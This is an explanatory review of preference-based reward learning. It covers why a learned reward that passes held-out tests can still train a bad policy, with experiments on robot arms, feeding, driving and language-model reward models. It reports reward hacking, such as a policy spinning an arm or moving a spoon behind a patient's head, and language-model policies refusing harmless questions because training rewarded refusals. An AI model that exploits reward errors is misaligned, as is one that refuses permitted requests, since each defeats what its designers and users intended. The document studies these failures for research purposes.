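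The same paper comes closest to testing whether learned scores hold at other lengths. The researchers trained the transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then updated the policy with shorter ones. The average success rate fell steadily:

| Segment length in the policy update | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% |

Halving the segment length made the policy only slightly worse, but at 8 steps it was just 7 points better than plain imitation and about as good as a policy trained on single-step scores. Performance may have fallen because the scores are less accurate for short segments, or because averaging over more steps makes the policy update more stable even when the scores are equally accurate.

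Another experiment changed the segment length in training and in the comparison together. As segments grew from one step to about 16, single-step updates became much worse, and they stayed poor at longer lengths. Segment updates declined much less. Shorter segments had more comparisons (20,000 at 32 steps against 10,000 at 64) to keep the total number of steps about equal. The decline therefore partly reflects fewer comparisons at longer lengths, although both kinds of update had the same data at each length. Verma and Metcalf found similar performance with segments of 50 and 200 steps, but they trained a new reward for each length, so their result does not show whether weights transfer between lengths.

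Preferences between longer clips can also be easier to interpret, because partial return and regret can agree on whole trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for this reason, even though this makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible for a preference.

Even a correct linear reward can give badly calibrated probabilities at a new segment length. Suppose one kind of driving is better by 0.04 per step. With summed rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people choose it 51% of the time after watching one step, 73% after 25 steps and 88% after 50. Accuracy need not change, because the predicted winner is the same at every length, but the log-likelihood will suffer if people do not become more consistent with longer clips. Preference Transformer and SPW average over steps instead of summing, so they predict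 51% at every length when all the steps are alike. Asking people to choose between long and short versions of the same behaviour would show whether sums or averages are closer to how they judge.

Kim and colleagues, Verma and Metcalf, Gao and colleagues and *PAWS* all judge their methods mainly by the resulting policies, rather than by accuracy on held-out comparisons. *PAWS* does compute accuracy on validation data, but uses it to decide when to stop training. A policy's success is only indirect evidence about the step rewards. A direct test would fit the reward on comparisons between segments of one length, then measure its accuracy on shorter and longer segments from new trajectories, with people judging segments of every length.

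## Why can a reward that passes a held-out test still train a bad policy?

Most studies test a learned reward on segments from the same source as the training segments. A reward can pass such a test and still train a bad policy, in three steps:

1. The test segments resemble the training segments, so the test shows only that the reward is accurate on familiar behaviour.
2. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever way raises the learned reward, whether the rise comes from better behaviour or from an error in the reward.
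3. The policy reaches segments unlike any in the training or test data, where nobody has checked the reward.

Suppose the car's reward has a fourth feature, the amount of steering-wheel movement. The driver doesn't care about it, so its true weight is 0, but the algorithm learns a weight of 0.02. In the recorded clips, wheel movement differs by at most 5 units between two segments, so the error changes the predicted reward gap by at most 0.1. If the other weights are right, the learned reward still picks the preferred segment in every test pair with a true gap above 0.1. But a new policy could shake the wheel constantly, add 500 units of movement, and gain 10 units of learned reward, enough to make up for 20 metres of summed lane offset.

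*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the problem as a distribution shift, in which the reward model learns from examples drawn from one distribution and the optimised policy produces examples from another. Even if the reward model predicts well on the first distribution, the policy may not behave well on the second. The review calls it reward hacking when a policy earns a high learned reward without a correspondingly high true reward. One common cause is causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour in the training data.

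### Accurate rewards and failed policies

The most detailed experiments on this failure are several years old and use small simulated tasks. Tien and colleagues trained reward networks on up to 52,326 comparisons, with answers taken directly from the true reward. They then compared a policy trained on each learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
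|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also be bad because reinforcement learning failed to find the behaviour that the reward favours. To check this, the researchers used the learned reward to score the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. The scores were 45.0 and 3.4 respectively for reaching, 277 and 124 for feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 for scratching. The policy trained on the learned reward was worse but scored higher in all three tasks, so the fault was in the reward.

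The reaching arm folded up and spun fast instead of moving to the target. The learned reward had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

The feeding error is the easiest to follow. The true reward falls with the distance between the spoon and the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In most recorded attempts the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position and the absolute distance changed together. The network learned to reduce the signed difference. If d is the number of centimetres by which the spoon is in front of the mouth, the error amounts to rewarding −d instead of −|d|:

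| Spoon position | d | True score, −\|d\| | Learned score, −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two scores agree on every comparison between positions in front of the mouth, but moving the spoon behind the patient's head gets a higher learned score than feeding the patient.

A test set from the same source can easily miss such behaviour. The test in this study used 60 trajectories. If 1% of trajectories from that source showed a certain behaviour, there would be a 55% chance that none of the 60 did. If one did, it would appear in only 59 of the 1,770 test pairs. A reward that got all 59 wrong and every other pair right would still have an accuracy of 96.7%.

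These rewards were neural networks, and a linear reward with suitable features would avoid some of the errors. The true reward in the reaching task is a weighted sum of the distance to the target and the squared size of the action, with both weights equal to −1. A linear reward with only those two features has no term that could favour spinning. But a designer who doesn't know which features matter may include many irrelevant ones, and each can receive a small wrong weight, like the wheel movement above.

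### What makes the failure more likely?

In the reaching task, 8 of the network's 13 inputs had no direct effect on the true reward. These distractor features included joint angles and joint speeds. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance worsened almost steadily as the researchers put more of them back. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. This small effect became large because the spinning arm turned much faster than the arm in the recorded trajectories.

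Removing the distractors did not help in the feeding task. The main error there involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward uses that position, so a designer could not have fixed the error by deleting an irrelevant input.

Missing inputs also caused failures. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded in 97% of attempts when the reward network could observe the food and in 4% when it could not. The reward then favoured bringing the spoon close to the mouth even if the food fell off. The policy itself did not need to observe the food, because one trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. The 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that the feeding results depend heavily on the set-up.

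Scratching was hard for another reason. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. The network had all the necessary measurements, but adding data, enlarging the network and removing distractors did not produce a successful policy. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had just made a scratch. This is a reason to include features that describe success directly in a linear reward.

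Tien and colleagues also tested four kinds of imperfect answers. The simulated person chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, gave less weight to the early part of each trajectory, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or answered 10% of questions wrongly. Policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. Rewards learned from Bradley–Terry answers or with skipped pairs were at least as accurate on the test as the reward learned from perfect answers, but trained much worse policies. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% trained worse policies than others with 98.5%. Adding more noisy comparisons seemed to make policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

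With perfect answers, more data raised both accuracy and success, but often not enough to produce a useful policy. The next table gives test accuracy, then success, for three training set sizes.

| Task | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9%, 4% | 96.2%, 5% | 96.6%, 10% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 6% | 96.0%, 44% | 97.6%, 60% |
| Scratching | 86.9%, 0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% |

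Feeding benefited most from the larger set, probably because it contains more attempts in which the spoon passes the mouth. In reaching, the average true return fell from −13.3 with the small set to −42.7 with the large one, although the success rate rose. The policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.6.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was an exception. With the large training set, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward. It ranked the two policies correctly, so the poor result came mainly from reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. A learned reward is therefore less likely to misrank policies when one measured quantity explains nearly all of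 a person's preferences.

### Why EPIC gave opposite verdicts

EPIC can be computed without training a policy, but the result still depends on which steps are used, as in the maze with the misplaced reward. Tien and colleagues measured the learned reward's EPIC distance to the true reward once on steps from the reward's training data and once on steps that the policy encountered during reinforcement learning.

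| Learned reward | Training steps | Policy's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The reward learned from noisy answers seemed better on the training steps, as did the reward from the larger network, but both were worse on the policy's steps. This is probably because both matched the true reward closely on familiar behaviour but extrapolated worse. The evidence of a reversal is weaker for feeding, where the differences are small and come from three training runs, than for the two networks.

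When the network could not observe the food, EPIC detected the problem on both sets of steps, with a distance of about 0.7 on each, compared with 0.17 and 0.31 for the fully informed reward. An error that affects ordinary training segments is therefore easier to detect than one that appears only in unusual behaviour. To find the second kind, we need steps from the trained policy, so we can no longer use EPIC to avoid training one.

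### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A policy can also do well during reward learning even though the final reward is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, the sampler is the policy that trains alongside the reward and supplies the segments for comparison. The reward changes while the sampler trains, so the sampler's success does not show that the final reward alone could train a good policy. Relearning tests this by freezing the final reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring that policy's true return.

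The HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons. The sampler's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training produced better samplers, but new policies trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

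The sampler that trained longest soon became competent, so most of its segments had a high true reward. The sampler that trained least supplied a mixture of poor, middling and good segments. A new policy starts with random behaviour and has to improve through stages that the skilled sampler's segments rarely covered. The researchers hypothesise that the reward fits the high-scoring region too closely and guides the policy poorly elsewhere. In their small grid environments, however, longer sampler training did not significantly increase the failures.

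One could avoid the problem by keeping the sampler and discarding the reward. According to the paper, this works if a single passable policy in the original environment is enough. It does not work for reusing the reward with a stronger algorithm, a different network or a new environment, and these are also the cases in which the learned weights need to generalise.

A second experiment used a grid with an inside and an outside room, joined by a small doorway. The agent earned reward for being inside. Samplers usually stayed inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room, and the reward network sometimes gave high values to squares there. With a single network, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble that averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, every new policy did at least as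 well as its sampler.

Averaging the rewards from several networks helps because random errors partly cancel. Suppose the true reward is 1 inside the room and 0 on 100 unfamiliar squares outside it, where the learned reward has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest error will be about 1.5 on average, so the new policy would leave the room. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.27 and the highest error to about 0.67, so the policy would stay inside. But networks that learn from the same comparisons often share errors, and averaging would not remove an error that all five share, such as giving more reward for a lower signed distance to the mouth.

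Both studies used simulated answers. The relearning paper also warns that its true rewards were simple and that what helped in small environments may not help in larger ones.

### Asking for the reason as well as the choice

More recent work tries to prevent causal confusion by collecting more information with each comparison. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The choices could reflect size or colour, but if the person adds "because it picks up the large box", that points to size.

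Their method uses a network to turn each trajectory into a vector z. A language model that stays fixed turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector u. The reward is z·θ. The method then splits z into a part that points along the reason and a part at a right angle to it:

z = z∥ + z⊥, where z∥ = (z·u / |u|²) u

The reward splits in the same way. For example, if z = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.5), the total reward of 4.4 consists of 2.4 from the part along the reason and 2.0 from the rest. The main loss applies the Bradley–Terry model only to the part along the reason. In the stricter of two versions, a second loss penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the rest. The looser version only encourages the reason's part to account for more of the preference than the rest does. A third loss stops the reason's part from making up the whole reward.

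With a single task, these losses would let the network represent colour along the direction labelled "larger". The experiments make this harder by combining four tasks. During training, the larger cube was always red in picking and pulling, and always blue in placing and pushing. The same reason, that the cube is larger, applied to all four tasks, so colour alone could not explain it.

The test reversed the colours. The table gives accuracy on the reversed colours for rewards that used camera images. These rewards were trained on all four tasks, except in the first row.

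| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Preferences only, all tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Reasons with the split, strict version | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

With the original colours, the single-task rewards were 83% to 100% accurate. Their scores of 17% and 5% are far below chance, which suggests that they had learned to follow colour. The advantage was smaller when the inputs were state measurements instead of images. In the four-task setting, the strict version raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%.

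Hwang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new task. They trained rewards on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking and placing it with a wall in the way, then tested them on picking and placing without a wall. Accuracy was 55% without reasons, 66% with the strict version and 63% with the looser one. The reasons helped, but the reward was still wrong about a third of the time, which makes it unreliable.

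Reasons may help even if people give them only occasionally. With reasons on a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking with reversed colours was 78%, compared with 54% for the single-task reward without them. Rewards learned with reasons also trained better policies than the alternatives did, both with reversed colours and on the new task. But the policies learned from recorded trajectories instead of exploring freely, so they had fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the reward. All the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and the reasons were correct by design. Real people may give reasons that are vague or that differ from why they chose.

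In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of clips of a vehicle driving off-road and selected reasons from a list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The network predicted both the choice and the reasons. The researchers also tried a regulariser that discourages large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. They then trained policies on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward, and tested them in four new scenes.

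| Training objective | Success, multiplier 0.1 | Success, multiplier 0.2 | Annotators' preference, 0.1 | Annotators' preference, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33% | 23% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65% | 67% |
| With the regulariser | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68% | 82% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67% | 80% |

The last two columns come from three people who compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. Adding reasons to the preferences improved every result, but adding the regulariser instead improved each one more and requires no extra answers from people. When the regulariser was already in use, adding reasons raised success at one multiplier and lowered it at the other. The study had only four scenes and three annotators, which is too few to determine how much the reasons contribute.

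The two studies also use reasons differently. Nayak and colleagues train the network to predict the reasons but don't force the reward to depend on them. Their approach resembles the method in the third row of the colour table, which did worse than the method that ties the reward to the reason. Nobody has yet tested that stricter method on reasons from real people.

### The evidence from language models

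For language models, held-out accuracy partly predicts policy quality, but how well depends on how the reward is used. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models with different shares of reversed labels and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their *RewardBench 2* test and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but all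 models with moderate to good scores produced similar policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if its test score was high. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation than other tests for rewards that reflect individual users' preferences. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features improved the policy's answers to mathematics problems by 1.5% on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% on unfamiliar ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, although a separate one penalised them.

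### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

If a policy exploits an error in the reward, comparisons of its new behaviour should expose the error. In the car example, the recorded clips hardly constrained the weight on wheel movement. Normal driving and constant shaking would differ by 500 units on that feature, so a single comparison between them could show that the weight is too high. Continuing to collect comparisons during training also covers new behaviour as the policy changes.

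However, Tien and colleagues found in a preliminary test that adding comparisons from the latest policy did not fix the problem. They started with the usual recorded trajectories, then sampled ten new ones from the latest policy. They compared these with one another and with the original trajectories, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. Even with their smallest starting set of 40 trajectories, this would add more than 22,000 comparisons. Test error remained very low, but the policies still performed poorly. The paper does not establish why. Correcting one error may lead the policy to another, or the short updates may have changed the reward too little.

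The relearning results also raise the concern that the reward may become less useful for training another policy from scratch if nearly all the new comparisons come from a skilled policy. Keeping comparisons of poor and mediocre behaviour in the data should reduce that risk, although the relearning study did not test this separately.

Choosing carefully among recorded trajectories may also help. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success. A reward for calm water would teach the agent to stop anywhere.

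One method chooses the trajectory whose position in a ranking would reveal most about the reward, asks for enough comparisons to find that position, and infers its order relative to all the others. In a task with lava to avoid, its average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mainly because the standard method learned a misleading clue in more of its runs. The evidence is weak, with p-values of up to 0.1. Choosing individual pairs by information gain or volume removal was often no better than the standard method. Inferring a ranking also means that one wrong answer can affect many pairs.

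### Limiting how far the policy can move

Tien and colleagues found that penalising policies for moving away from the reward's training data made them even worse. Such a penalty could help if the reward is reliable only near that data. To calculate it, they trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes steps in the reward's training data from steps taken by a policy. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how different the two sets of steps are, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four multipliers they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped.

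The discriminator was also a learned function, and the researchers did not update it while the policy trained. A policy could therefore reach unfamiliar steps that the discriminator wrongly classed as familiar, and so exploit errors in the discriminator as well as in the learned reward. This result is evidence against a penalty based on a fixed discriminator, but other limits might work, as the researchers suggest.

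For language models, the usual penalty compares the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the same response. The algorithm can calculate these directly, without a discriminator. But the penalty does not make every reward safe to optimise. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty in their PPO runs, and policies still did badly when the reward model came from a different base model. A strict limit also prevents the policy from finding behaviour that is both new and better.

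Nayak and colleagues' regulariser limits the reward instead of the policy. It penalises large or rapidly changing rewards during training, which should make extreme values on unfamiliar steps less likely. Its good results in the off-road study support this approach, but that study did not measure how far the policies moved from the training data.

Ensembles also limit the damage without directly restricting the policy. The evidence for them here comes from the two-room grid, where different networks made different errors on unfamiliar squares. They are less promising when a misleading clue appears throughout the training data, because every network can learn it.

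### Testing on segments from the trained policy

The most direct test is to show people clips from the new policy alongside clips of earlier behaviour and check whether the learned reward predicts their choices. This test would have quickly exposed the problem in all three of Tien and colleagues' main tasks. The learned reward scored the failed policy higher on average than the successful one, but viewers would probably have preferred the arm that reached its target. In practice there is no policy trained on the true reward to compare with, but demonstrations or the best recorded trajectories can take its place.

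Wen and colleagues built test sets with responses from the same language model that they later optimised. Compared with the original test set, the rank correlation between test accuracy and policy quality fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This seems to be only limited evidence against testing a reward on the policy's own behaviour, because the responses seem to have come from the model before optimisation and so would not include the behaviour that the reward later encouraged. For PPO, accuracy was more informative when the preferred response in each test pair ranked high under the true reward, which fits the idea that a test should concentrate on the behaviour that an optimised policy is likely to produce.

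Some checks don't require a trained policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested learned rewards on hand-made inputs that might never occur naturally. One reward, which they had fitted to numerical reward values instead of comparisons, seemed to detect when an agent reached a goal square. When they removed the goal from the image, the reward still gave 1, its output for success. The agent covers the goal on arrival, so the reward had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. For the feeding robot, a similar check would be to place the spoon behind the patient's head and see whether the reward rises. With a linear reward, it is often enough to check whether each weight's sign makes sense.

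These checks can also raise false alarms. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the grid, their faulty reward gave badly wrong values, but a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The same reward would fail if the agent could reach an object that removed the goals. A check on hand-made inputs can identify an error, but finding out whether the error matters in a given environment requires training a new policy there. Each time someone refits the reward or changes the environment, the policy may learn different behaviour, so the test needs new clips and new answers.
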